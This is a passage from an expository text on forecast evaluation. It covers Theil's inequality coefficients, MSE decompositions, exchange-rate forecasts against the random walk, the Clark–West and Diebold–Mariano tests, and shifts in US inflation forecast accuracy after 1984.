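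In both splits of the MSE for the Dutch consumption prices, bias accounts for 61 per cent, and neither the variance proportion nor the regression proportion reaches 1 per cent. Raising all six forecasts by 1.9 points would have cut the MSE from 6.2 to 2.4. Unlike U1, these proportions are the same whether the data are percentage changes or index numbers.

### The best forecast varies less than the outcomes

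The variance proportion is zero only if forecasts vary exactly as much as outcomes. Aiming for zero therefore conflicts with Mincer and Zarnowitz's point that good forecasts vary less than outcomes.

The best possible forecast is the conditional mean, m. Let e be the surprise, so that the outcome is Y = m + e. If the surprise tended to be positive when m was high, the forecaster could use that fact to improve m, and m would not have been the conditional mean. So m and e are uncorrelated, and

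Var(Y) = Var(m) + Var(e)

The forecasts must vary less than the outcomes unless there are no surprises. Weather models trained to minimise squared error produce overly smooth maps for the same reason.

The covariance between m and Y is just Var(m), so the correlation r equals sₚ / sₒ. Put this into the second split and the regression term disappears, as it should for a forecast that nobody can improve. Put it into the first and the variance term becomes (1 − r)²sₒ². Since the MSE is (1 − r²)sₒ², the variance proportion of the best possible forecast is

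(1 − r) / (1 + r)

In the series with a = 0.5, r is also 0.5, so the variance proportion is one third. It would be 5 per cent if r were 0.9, and 82 per cent if r were 0.1. The best forecast therefore looks worse by this measure when the series is harder to predict.

The no-change forecast does very well by this standard, although its MSE is a third higher than the best forecast's. Its forecasts are last period's outcomes, so they vary as much as the outcomes do and have no long-run bias. Its variance proportion is therefore 0 and its covariance proportion is 1, which exactly meets the EViews manual's criterion for a good forecast. The second split shows the fault, because a quarter of the MSE is in the regression term, and halving the forecasts removes that quarter. According to the Economics Network, Granger and Newbold preferred the second split and questioned the idea that an optimal forecast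 should have the same standard deviation as the series.

However, a high disturbance proportion doesn't prove that a forecast is accurate. Always forecasting the long-run average of this series gives no bias and no regression error, so all of the MSE is disturbance, but the MSE is as large as that of the no-change forecast. The proportions describe the kind of error, so they have to be read together with the MSE.

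Real forecasts often vary too much, whereas the variance proportion leads people to worry that they vary too little. Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the second split to nine sets of American business forecasts, covering annual levels of national product, consumption, investment and industrial production over ten or eleven years. In all nine sets, the forecasts varied more than the outcomes and the slope was below 1. One set of forecasts of gross national product had almost no bias, but the slope accounted for 55 per cent of its MSE. Its RMSE was $7.9 billion, which a straight-line correction would have reduced to about $5 billion.

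Such a correction will help next year only if the same faults persist, and with eleven observations some of them may be due to chance. Mincer and Zarnowitz pointed out that even forecasts with no bias and a true slope of 1 will show some bias and a slope other than 1 in a small sample, so they tested whether the departures were larger than chance would produce. Ahlburg (1984), in *Forecast evaluation and improvement using Theil's decomposition*, used data on price expectations and housing starts to show how the second split suggests a correction that may improve forecasts.

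### U1 in current software and research

Critics have argued against U1 for half a century. Besides Granger and Newbold, the Economics Network cites Bliemel's *Theil's Forecasting Accuracy Coefficient* (1973) on U1's limitations, and lists Bliemel and Ahlburg among U2's supporters. Signorell, whose R function computes U2 by default, recommends it because of U1's "serious disadvantages".

Other packages have kept U1. The comparison tool in EViews' *Forecast Evaluation* shades the best of several forecasts under each of four measures, including U1, so it could highlight the forecast that is three times too large. The developers of gretl, a free econometrics package, decided in gretl's *U_2 Theil fcast measure* (2021) to print U2 for time series and U1 for other data, because U2 needs a previous value and data such as a survey of households have no natural order. But for such data one can still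 divide the forecast's MSE by that of a simple rule, such as forecasting the same average for everyone. A contributor to the gretl mailing list also defended U1 because it works when some values are zero, but this is an advantage only over versions of U2 that divide by individual outcomes.

Researchers still use U1 to compare models. Agyemang, Rodrigo and Agbenyeavu (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures*, forecast monthly influenza A cases with two traditional statistical methods and six neural networks. They trained the models on data for 2009–2022 and tested them on the twelve months of 2023. U1 was one of their four measures. The networks' average scores on the test data were:

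| Network | MSE | Rank by MSE | U1 | Rank by U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.0433 | 1 | 0.469 | 1 |
| GRU | 0.0486 | 2 | 0.547 | 5 |
| BiLSTM | 0.0502 | 3 | 0.501 | 4 |
| BiGRU | 0.0519 | 4 | 0.477 | 2 |
| LSTM | 0.0545 | 5 | 0.482 | 3 |
| Simple RNN | 0.0602 | 6 | 0.551 | 6 |

The GRU falls from second place to fifth. Dividing each network's RMSE by its U1 gives a denominator of about 0.40 for the GRU and 0.48 for the LSTM. The outcomes were the same for both, so the GRU must have made smaller forecasts, which made its U1 worse. This calculation is approximate because the published scores are averages over several runs. The gap in MSE between the two networks is also smaller than the standard error of either, so their order by MSE is uncertain.

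ARIMA, a traditional method that forecasts a series from its own past values and errors, has the lowest U1, 0.466. Agyemang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all the networks were clearly superior. Their table lists an MSE of 875 million for ARIMA, but that is in squared cases, while the networks' errors are measured on data rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The monthly counts ranged from 12 to 151,234. If the rescaling used that range, ARIMA's MSE becomes about 0.038, which is lower than the Transformer's.

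That doesn't prove that ARIMA won. Its printed MSE is the square of its MAE. Both could be correct only if all twelve errors were the same size, so at least one is probably wrong. A correctly computed U2 for each model would have avoided the problem with units and shown whether any of the eight did better than repeating the previous month's count.

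## Exchange rates against the no-change forecast: what a ratio near one shows

Exchange rates are a hard test for any model because the no-change forecast, which repeats the last value, is very difficult to beat. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, compared the leading economic models of that decade with this forecast, and none had a lower RMSE. Economists have spent forty years trying to overturn the result, and the average U2 in their published studies is about 1.04. To interpret a U2 this close to one, we need to know what value a useless model would produce and how much U2 varies by chance.

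### Meese and Rogoff's comparison

The three economic models explain an exchange rate by differences between two countries. All three are versions of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅B + a₆B\* + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of foreign currency, m is the money supply and y is real income (both in logarithms), r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation, B is the cumulated trade balance and u is the error. An asterisk marks the foreign country. The Frenkel–Bilson model assumes purchasing power parity, meaning that exchange rates keep prices equal across countries, and leaves out π and B. The Dornbusch–Frankel model assumes that prices adjust slowly and adds π. The Hooper–Morton model uses every term.

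Meese and Rogoff also tried several purely statistical methods and the forward rate, which is the price traders agree on today for currency to be delivered later.

The monthly data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. Meese and Rogoff first estimated each model on the data up to November 1976, then re-estimated it every month. They forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen, the pound and a weighted average of currencies at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. This gave about 55 forecasts at one month and 44 at twelve.

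Like Lips and Schouten in the Dutch study, Meese and Rogoff gave the economic models the actual future values of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, so bad forecasts of those variables could not explain the models' failure. Meese and Rogoff also tested the models out of sample, which the Dutch study did not do.

None of the models had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast at any horizon in the main comparison. Equations for the demand for money were breaking down at the time, so Meese and Rogoff also ran versions with price levels in place of money supplies. The RMSEs of those versions give these values of U2:

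| Dollar against | Months ahead | No-change RMSE (%) | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| Weighted average | 1 | 1.99 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
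| Weighted average | 12 | 8.65 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The no-change forecast was inaccurate in absolute terms, with an RMSE of 18 per cent for the yen a year ahead, but the models were worse. Ranking by MAE gave virtually the same order, so the result was not due to the use of squared error.

A few variants beat the no-change forecast. The Hooper–Morton model, with past inflation as the measure of expected inflation, had a lower RMSE than no change for the yen at six months, but not at one or twelve. Some combinations of two forecasts also beat no change, but none did so for more than one exchange rate. Anyone who tries this many variants should expect some to beat it by chance.

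The twelve-month results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because the 44 forecasts overlap and cover only about four separate years. Using actual values may also have helped the models less than Meese and Rogoff intended. *How Well Do Monetary Fundamentals Forecast Exchange Rates?* (Neely and Sarno, 2002) reports that later researchers got better exchange-rate forecasts from the Federal Reserve's predictions of money and output than from the actual values.

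### The record up to 2024

Economists first responded by letting the coefficients change over time, adding data or using more flexible equations. According to Neely and Sarno, these attempts either failed immediately or stopped working when the method or data changed slightly. Mark (1995) reported some success at longer horizons. His model calculates a "fundamental" value of the currency from money and output, then predicts that the exchange rate will move towards it over the next one to sixteen quarters. Seven years later, however, Neely and Sarno still found no model that consistently beat the no-change forecast.

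Later models added new variables. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list half a dozen papers in which models based on the Taylor rule, a formula for how central banks set interest rates, predicted exchange rates better than a random walk. *Exchange Rate Prediction Redux* (Cheung, Chinn and colleagues, 2017) added such models to its comparison with the random walk, along with others that use the yield curve and measures of risk and liquidity.

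In *Exchange rate predictability*, the broadest survey, Jackson and Magkonis (2024) collected 8,413 published ratios of a model's RMSE to the random walk's. The mean was 1.042 and the standard deviation 0.231. They then estimated how the ratio varied with each study's features. Models based on purchasing power parity had ratios about 7 per cent lower than monetary models, and nonlinear models had ratios about 5 per cent higher than linear ones. Each extra year of forecast horizon lowered the ratio by roughly 2 per cent. Taylor-rule models were no better than monetary ones, and more recent forecast periods made no difference.

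Jackson and Magkonis conclude that linear models based on purchasing power parity outperform the random walk. But the 7 per cent figure compares these models with monetary models, so it does not by itself put the ratio below 1. They also found ratios about 3 per cent lower in the top journals and treat this as publication bias, although those journals may also attract better models.

### Why U2 rises above 1 when changes are unpredictable

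Let Δ be the change in an exchange rate and f the change that a model forecasts. The no-change forecast sets f to zero, so its MSE is the average of Δ². For the model,

E(Δ − f)² = E(Δ²) − 2E(fΔ) + E(f²)

If nobody can predict the changes and they average zero, then E(fΔ) is zero, so the model's MSE exceeds that of the no-change forecast by the average of f². Suppose monthly changes have a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3 per cent) and f² averages 0.45. The model's expected MSE is then 9.45, so the relative MSE is 1.05 and U2 is about 1.02.

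A U2 of 1.02 is then what to expect from a model whose forecasts contain no information, and does not mean that the model predicts the wrong direction. By the same arithmetic, uninformative forecasts whose average square was about 9 per cent of the variance of the actual changes would typically produce the mean of 1.042 in Jackson and Magkonis's collection.

A model can even be true and still do worse than no change, because the forecaster has to estimate its coefficients. Suppose that

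Δ = βx + e

where x is known in advance and has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and e is an unpredictable surprise with variance v. The forecaster estimates β from R earlier months. The estimate has a variance of about v/R, so

MSE of the model ≈ v + v/R

MSE of no change = v + β²

The true model is more accurate than the no-change forecast only if v/R is smaller than β². If x explains 1 per cent of a total variance of 9, then β² is 0.09 and v is 8.91, and the forecaster needs about 100 months of data to match the no-change forecast. Meese and Rogoff had 45 months for their first estimates. With that many, the true model's expected U2 is 1.006. If six unrelated variables together explain the same 1 per cent, it is about 1.06.

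Estimation error might therefore have explained the 1983 results. Meese and Rogoff tested this in a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983). They tried a wide range of coefficients drawn from theory and from earlier research on money demand and purchasing power parity, and estimated only the intercepts. The models still forecast poorly at one to twelve months, although the no-change forecast's advantage shrank as the horizon approached a year. Something was wrong with the models themselves, at least over short periods, but Meese and Rogoff couldn't identify a single main cause.

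### Clark and West's correction

Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a way to allow for the extra error. A model is nested in a larger one if setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero gives the smaller model. The no-change forecast is nested in most exchange-rate models, since setting every coefficient in a forecast of the change to zero gives a forecast of no change.

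Let f₁ be the smaller model's forecast, f₂ the larger model's and y the outcome. Clark and West subtract the average squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's MSE:

adjusted MSE₂ = average of (y − f₂)² − average of (f₁ − f₂)²

When the smaller model is no change, the gap is f, and the adjustment removes the E(f²) that useless forecasts add to the MSE. In the example, the adjusted MSE is 9.45 − 0.45 = 9, the same as for no change. The MSE of no change minus the adjusted MSE is the average of 2fΔ. This average is positive if the exchange rate tends to move in the direction that the model forecasts, with more weight on large actual changes and large forecast changes.

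To carry out the test, the researcher calculates

(y − f₁)² − [(y − f₂)² − (f₁ − f₂)²]

for each period and divides the average by its standard error. A result above 1.645 is evidence at the 5 per cent level that the larger model's extra variables help. For forecasts more than one period ahead, the standard error has to allow for correlation between successive errors.

Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the smaller model was true, so a test at the 10 per cent level should have favoured the larger model 10 per cent of the time. In the median set, the test favoured it less than 1 per cent of the time without the correction to the MSEs and about 8 per cent with it.

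But forecasts that pass the test can still be less accurate than no change. Suppose that the model's MSE is 9.2 instead of 9.45. U2 is then 1.01, while the adjusted MSE is 8.75, below the 9 for no change. The forecasts do contain information, and someone who knew the best multiplier, 0.28, could use it to reduce U2 to 0.998. That gain is so small that the test statistic's expected value would reach 1.645 only with about 700 monthly forecasts. One economist can therefore correctly report that a model predicts exchange rates while another correctly reports that it has a higher RMSE than no change.

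### The Diebold–Mariano test

A U2 below 1 may also be luck. Diebold and Mariano's test, published in 1995, is the usual way to check. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set it out as follows for T pairs of forecasts made h periods ahead:

1. For each period, calculate dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ², the difference between the squared errors of the two forecasts. Another loss function can replace the square.
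2. Take the average of these differences, d̄.
3. Estimate their long-run variance, ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁), where γ₀ is the variance of d and γⱼ is its covariance with its own value j periods earlier. The covariances are needed because a single surprise can affect h successive forecasts.
4. Calculate DM = √T × d̄ / ω. In a large sample, two equally accurate methods will give a value beyond ±1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time.

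The test finds differences too often in small samples. A correction from 1997 multiplies DM by √[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T] and compares the result with Student's t distribution, which has a higher threshold when T is small.

The correction changes the result for the Dutch consumption-price forecasts. Over the six years, the squared error of the no-change forecast minus that of the planning bureau's forecast was 23.4, 67.0, 99.0, −9.6, 10.4 and 0.5. The average is 31.8 and, with h = 1, ω is 38.7, so DM is 2.01, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The corrected statistic is 1.84, below the threshold of 2.57 for six observations, so the difference is not statistically significant, even though the bureau's MSE was 84 per cent lower than that of no change. Nearly all of the gain came from 1949 to 1951, and three good years could be due to chance.

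Longer horizons cause a different problem, since the estimate of ω² can be negative. The test statistic then doesn't exist, because it would need the square root of a negative number. The differences from the average always add up to zero, so if the formula included every possible covariance, ω² would be exactly zero. With eight forecasts made six periods ahead, it includes five of the seven covariances, and random variation easily pushes the total below zero. Harvey and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each combination of horizon and sample size. When the two forecasts were equally accurate and their errors had no correlation over time, they got a negative estimate this often:

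| Horizon | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 35.2% | 17.5% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Strong correlation over time lowers these figures, for example to 12 per cent for 16 forecasts at horizon 6. But researchers do work with such samples. When Harvey and colleagues copied the design of a published study of euro-area inflation, which had 21 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead, about a third of the estimates were negative.

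Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test always finds a difference. In the worst of Harvey and colleagues' simulations, this led a test at the 10 per cent level to find a difference between equally accurate forecasts almost half the time. Counting every negative estimate as "no difference" reduced the false findings to about 16 per cent at most, but made the test worse at detecting real differences. For horizons beyond one period, Harvey and colleagues recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone, whose variance estimate cannot be negative. At a horizon of one period, they found the corrected Diebold–Mariano test reliable and better at detecting differences.

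### How much test data a given gain needs

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how large an improvement must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Ashley simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and recorded the ratio of their MSEs that chance alone exceeded only 5 per cent of the time. Converted into reductions in MSE, the results for errors without correlation over time are:

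| Correlation between the two forecasts' errors | 10 test periods | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |

With 40 test periods and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' errors, a model needs an MSE 37 per cent lower than its rival's, or an RMSE about 21 per cent lower. The required gain is smaller when the errors are highly correlated, because most surprises then affect both forecasts equally and cancel out of the comparison. Errors in exchange rate forecasts are often highly correlated, since any cautious forecast is close to no change.

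Ashley concludes that establishing a 20 per cent reduction in MSE typically takes more than 100 test periods. The table supports this for moderately correlated errors, but at a correlation of 0.9 a little over 40 periods are enough. Ashley also describes an MSE ratio of 1.45 as a 45 per cent reduction, but the smaller MSE is 31 per cent below the larger.

Correlation in the errors over time usually raises the requirement. If each forecast's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous values and with the other forecast's errors, a reduction of 29 per cent is necessary even with 160 periods. More data are also necessary when the errors have more extreme values than the normal distribution, except when the two forecasts' errors are highly correlated.

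These figures apply to a comparison of two forecasts chosen in advance. Someone who tries twenty models and reports the best one needs a larger gain than the table gives. The simulations also hold relative accuracy constant over time, but it changed for US inflation forecasts after 1984.

### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) objected that much of the literature was using the test to compare models, when he and Mariano had intended it for comparing forecasts.

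The Dutch case compares forecasts, because the test needs only the bureau's published numbers and the outcomes. To compare models, researchers usually run an out-of-sample test on past data, whose outcomes are already known. Diebold calls this a pseudo-out-of-sample comparison and argues that there are simpler and more convincing methods that use the full sample. Splitting the data leaves fewer observations for estimating the models and few for testing them, and Ashley's figures show how little a short test period can establish.

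Hansen and Timmermann (2015) replied that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those in surveys, because there are so few of them. Their reply explains why economists wanted to use the test on models, but not whether it works on them. Harvey and colleagues provide some evidence that it can when neither model is nested in the other. In their simulations of forecasts from two such linear models, estimating the models barely changed how often the test gave false results. But most comparisons with the no-change forecast involve nested models, and Clark and West's simulations show that the uncorrected test performs very badly for those.

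Neely and Sarno accept that full-sample methods are more precise and better at detecting predictability, but point out that testing a model on later data held back from estimation also checks whether its coefficients are stable. A full-sample comparison also has to penalise extra coefficients, because a larger model always fits the sample at least as well as one nested in it.

Under Diebold's distinction between comparing models and comparing forecasts, Meese and Rogoff were comparing models. Nobody could have issued their forecasts at the time, because they relied on future money supplies and interest rates. Many of the models had fitted the data of the 1970s well but forecast the later months poorly.

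## US inflation before and after 1984: the same models ranked differently in two periods

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, tested the same models of US inflation over 1970–1983 and 1984–2004. The models beat the no-change forecast in the first period but did worse than it in the second, even though their own errors had more than halved. The exchange-rate models rarely beat the no-change forecast in any period.

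### Four quarters ahead in both periods

Stock and Watson forecast the average rate of inflation over the next one, two, four or eight quarters, using the price index for gross domestic product (GDP). Their benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own past. Four quarters ahead, it has the form

π̄ₜ₊₄ − πₜ = μ + α₁Δπₜ + α₂Δπₜ₋₁ + … + error

where πₜ is inflation in the latest quarter, Δπₜ is its latest change and π̄ₜ₊₄ is average inflation over the coming year. A Phillips curve adds a measure of economic activity, usually unemployment, because inflation tends to rise when few people are out of work. The third method is the naive forecast of Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*: inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. This is the no-change forecast of annual inflation, so it is the benchmark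 for U2 at four quarters.

For each quarter, Stock and Watson re-estimated the models and again chose how many past values to include, using only data from 1960 up to that quarter. This made the test out-of-sample, but it used the data as revised by 2005, which forecasters did not have at the time.

They report the autoregression's RMSE and the other methods' relative MSEs, from which the remaining figures here follow:

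| Forecast, four quarters ahead | RMSE 1970–83 | RMSE 1984–2004 | MSE relative to autoregression 1970–83 | Same, 1984–2004 | U2 1970–83 | U2 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.89 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Phillips curve, unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| Phillips curve, capacity utilisation | 1.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.23 |
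| Phillips curve, output growth | 1.82 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| Naive forecast | 1.95 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The naive forecast was the worst of the five before 1984 and the best afterwards. The RMSE of the unemployment-based Phillips curve fell by more than a percentage point, but it went from 9 per cent below the naive forecast's RMSE to 29 per cent above it.

Eight quarters ahead, the capacity-utilisation model's MSE was 45 per cent below the autoregression's in the early period and 52 per cent above it in the later one. Stock and Watson mistakenly describe these as differences in RMSE. The model's RMSE was 26 per cent lower in the early period and 23 per cent higher in the later one.

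Atkeson and Ohanian had already found that no Phillips curve beat the naive forecast over the previous 15 years. Their comparison covered 264 specifications, with RMSEs from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the naive forecast, as *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (Stock and Watson, 2008) reports.

### Why the errors fell and the ratios rose

Stock and Watson's 2007 explanation treats inflation as a moving trend plus a temporary disturbance:

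πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

A shock ε shifts the trend permanently, while a disturbance η lasts one quarter. The estimated standard deviation of ε fell from 0.91 percentage points in 1960–1983 to 0.26 in 1984–2004, while that of η changed little, from 0.66 to 0.61.

Average inflation over the coming year includes next quarter's trend shock in all four quarters, the following shock in three, and so on. Trend shocks therefore add (16 + 9 + 4 + 1)/16, or 1.875, times the variance of ε to the MSE of a four-quarter forecast. Temporary disturbances add a quarter of the variance of η. Estimating the current trend, which nobody can observe directly, also adds some error.

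The naive forecast has a larger error, because last year's average still reflects the trend from before the latest shocks and contains last year's disturbances. Under this model, its MSE is 2.75 times the variance of ε plus half the variance of η. In squared percentage points:

| | 1960–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Future trend shocks | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty about the current trend | 0.32 | 0.13 |
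| Future temporary disturbances | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MSE of the best forecast from past inflation | 1.99 | 0.35 |
| MSE of the naive forecast | 2.52 | 0.37 |
| Relative MSE | 0.79 | 0.94 |

After 1984, the best achievable MSE for inflation forecasts fell by more than four fifths. But the naive forecast became harder to improve on, because even a forecaster who knew the model exactly could take only 6 per cent off its MSE, compared with 21 per cent before. Averaging the past year is a poor method when the trend moves quickly, but close to the best possible when the trend hardly moves.

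This explains why the Phillips curve's advantage shrank, but not why its MSE ended up 66 per cent above that of the naive forecast. Stock and Watson give two further reasons. The right weights on past inflation had changed, but a model estimated on all data since 1960 still partly reflected the 1970s. Economic activity also fluctuated less after the mid-1980s (the Great Moderation), so it helped less in forecasting inflation.

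The effect of unemployment on inflation may not have changed. In one of their equations, the coefficient on unemployment, measured as a deviation from its trend, went from −0.37 in the first period to −0.10 in the second. The standard errors were 0.26 and 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rossi's (2021) *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* gives examples in which relative accuracy changes although every coefficient stays the same. Suppose a series changes by βx + e, as in the exchange-rate example, and a forecaster knows both β and x in advance. The model's MSE is the variance of e, and the no-change forecast's MSE is that variance plus β² times the variance of x. If β and both variances are 1, the relative MSE is 0.5. If the variance of x then falls to 0.1, the relative MSE rises to 0.91, although the model is still true and its errors are as small as before.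 Coefficients can also change without affecting accuracy if changes in the variances offset them. Rossi therefore advises forecasters to test for changes in accuracy directly, rather than rely on tests for changes in coefficients.

### Comparing scores from different periods

In 1970–1983, the unemployment-based Phillips curve was more accurate than the autoregression, but comparing RMSEs from different periods can reverse that ranking. If one economist tested the Phillips curve on 1970–1983 and another tested the autoregression on 1984–2004, their RMSEs would be 1.77 and 0.62, and the autoregression would look almost three times as accurate.

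Dividing by the naive forecast's error doesn't solve the problem. U2 is 0.91 for the Phillips curve and 1.06 for the autoregression, so the Phillips curve now looks better, even though it was worse than the autoregression in 1984–2004. U2 corrects for the size of the naive forecast's errors in each period, but not for how much room there was to improve on them. Ranking the two models requires testing both on the same dates, and the ranking applies only to those dates.

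Pooling the two periods, weighted by length, gives the Phillips curve an MSE for 1970–2004 about 7 per cent lower than the naive forecast's, or a U2 of 0.96. The Phillips curve is more accurate overall, despite being less accurate in the final 21 years, because 88 per cent of the naive forecast's total squared error comes from the first 14.

### How firm is the reversal?

To see how much relative MSEs vary by chance, Stock and Watson simulated 5,000 histories of inflation from their trend model. The standard errors for the naive forecast's MSE relative to the autoregression's, four quarters ahead, were 0.20 in the early period and 0.18 in the later one. The relative MSEs of 1.06 and 0.89 are both within one standard error of 1, so the change in the two methods' ranking may be due to chance. The Phillips curve's relative MSE changed much more, rising from 0.88 to 1.48, but Stock and Watson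 give no standard errors for it.

In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson report a more cautious study by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken, who concluded that much of the Phillips curve's poor record could be due to chance, even if the underlying relationship was stable. One reason is that four-quarter forecasts overlap, so the years 1990–2003 contain only 14 separate errors.

The evidence that inflation itself changed is much stronger. Stock and Watson knew about the Great Moderation when they chose 1984 as the dividing line, which makes an ordinary test for a break at that date too likely to find one. They also used a test that searches for the most likely break date and sets a higher threshold to allow for the search. This test still rejected stability at the 1 per cent level.

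In *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?*, Lanne and Luoto (2010) object to the benchmark, an ordinary autoregression, and replace it with a "noncausal" one, in which current inflation depends on future inflation. A forecaster can't observe future inflation but can simulate the model's future errors. Past inflation helps to predict these errors when they aren't normally distributed.

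In forecasts four quarters ahead, the noncausal model had an RMSE of 1.64 in 1970–1983, compared with 1.89 for the ordinary autoregression. Afterwards, both had an RMSE of 0.62. The unemployment-based Phillips curve had an MSE relative to the noncausal model of 1.18 before 1984 and 1.46 after. By this measure, the Phillips curve was less accurate than the noncausal model even before 1984.

Lanne and Luoto conclude that inflation became hardly any harder to forecast with Phillips curves. Their results support this at one and two quarters ahead, where the relative MSE fell slightly, but at eight quarters it rose substantially, from 0.93 to 1.66. The naive forecast still improved, with its relative MSE at four quarters falling from 1.41 to 0.88. A better benchmark resolves part of the puzzle, mostly by making the early Phillips curves look worse.

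### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

The same pattern appears in forecasts that people actually issued. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, compared the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff with the median of a survey of private forecasters. Their naive forecast of inflation was again the average of the past four quarters, this time calculated from the data available when the forecasters were at work. For inflation in the single quarter a year ahead, the results were:

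| | 1974–91 | 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, naive forecast | 6.51 | 0.93 |
| MSE, Federal Reserve | 2.47 | 0.71 |
| MSE, private forecasters | 4.04 | 1.10 |
| Relative MSE, Federal Reserve against naive | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Relative MSE, private against naive | 0.62 | 1.18 |

The staff's MSE fell by about 70 per cent, but their advantage over the naive forecast shrank from 62 to 24 per cent. With only 40 quarters in the later period, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant.

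The staff's forecasts of output growth deteriorated further relative to a forecast that growth would equal its past average. A year ahead, the relative MSE rose from 0.80 to 1.29, and this time the difference was significant. The staff's forecasts had become less accurate than the constant forecast, even though their own MSE had fallen by about 40 per cent.

D'Agostino and Whelan also conclude, from a regression of actual inflation on both forecasts, that the Federal Reserve lost most of its lead over private forecasters in forecasting a year ahead. Between the early and later periods, the coefficient on the staff forecast fell from 1.57 to 0.28, no longer distinguishable from zero, and the share of the variation in inflation that the two forecasts together explained fell from 65 to 10 per cent. The MSEs for inflation do not show this loss. The staff's MSE was 61 per cent of the private forecasters'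 in the early period and 64 per cent in the later one.

The two methods can disagree because a regression corrects for constant bias, while an MSE includes it. Rossi notes that both sets of forecasters predicted too much inflation for two decades after 1980. If the private forecasters overpredicted by more, the staff could have kept a lower MSE without being any better at predicting when inflation would rise or fall.

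D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that Federal Reserve staff once had inside knowledge of how much inflation policy-makers would tolerate, and that this knowledge became less valuable when the Fed began explaining its decisions publicly in 1994. The staff kept their advantage in forecasting the current quarter's inflation, for which a large team can track detailed price data.

### Choosing where to split the sample

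A comparison of two periods depends on where one ends and the other begins. In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson divided the record more finely and forecast consumer price inflation four quarters ahead. Their figures give these ratios of RMSEs for a Phillips curve based on unemployment:

| Period | Against the autoregression | Against the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–76 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
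| 1977–84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 1985–92 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1993–2000 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| 2001–07 | 0.98 | 1.19 |

For this price index, the Phillips curve was still slightly more accurate than the naive forecast in the eight years after 1984. Combining those years with the 1990s hides this. The Phillips curve was less accurate than the autoregression only in 1993–2000, and the two were level again in 2001–2007, when the autoregression did badly.

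A single year can also affect the comparison. Stock and Watson describe a study of 1983–2003 in which a model built from many indicators had an RMSE 20 per cent lower than an autoregression's. They attribute this surprisingly good result to the weak benchmark and the inclusion of 1983.

They also examined when the Phillips curve forecast well. It tended to forecast better than their best model based on past inflation when unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points above or below its long-run trend, and worse when unemployment was close to the trend. A forecaster could not have used this rule as it stands, because the trend estimate relied partly on later data. But the pattern supports their suspicion that a practical forecaster who learned that unemployment was about to jump by two points would lower the inflation forecast, regardless of the average scores.

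### Tests that follow accuracy over time

Because the Diebold–Mariano test compares average accuracy, gains in one decade can cancel losses in another. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed two tests that follow relative accuracy through the sample. The fluctuation test works like this:

1. Take the differences in squared error from the Diebold–Mariano test, average them over a moving window of m periods, and call the result d̄ₜ.
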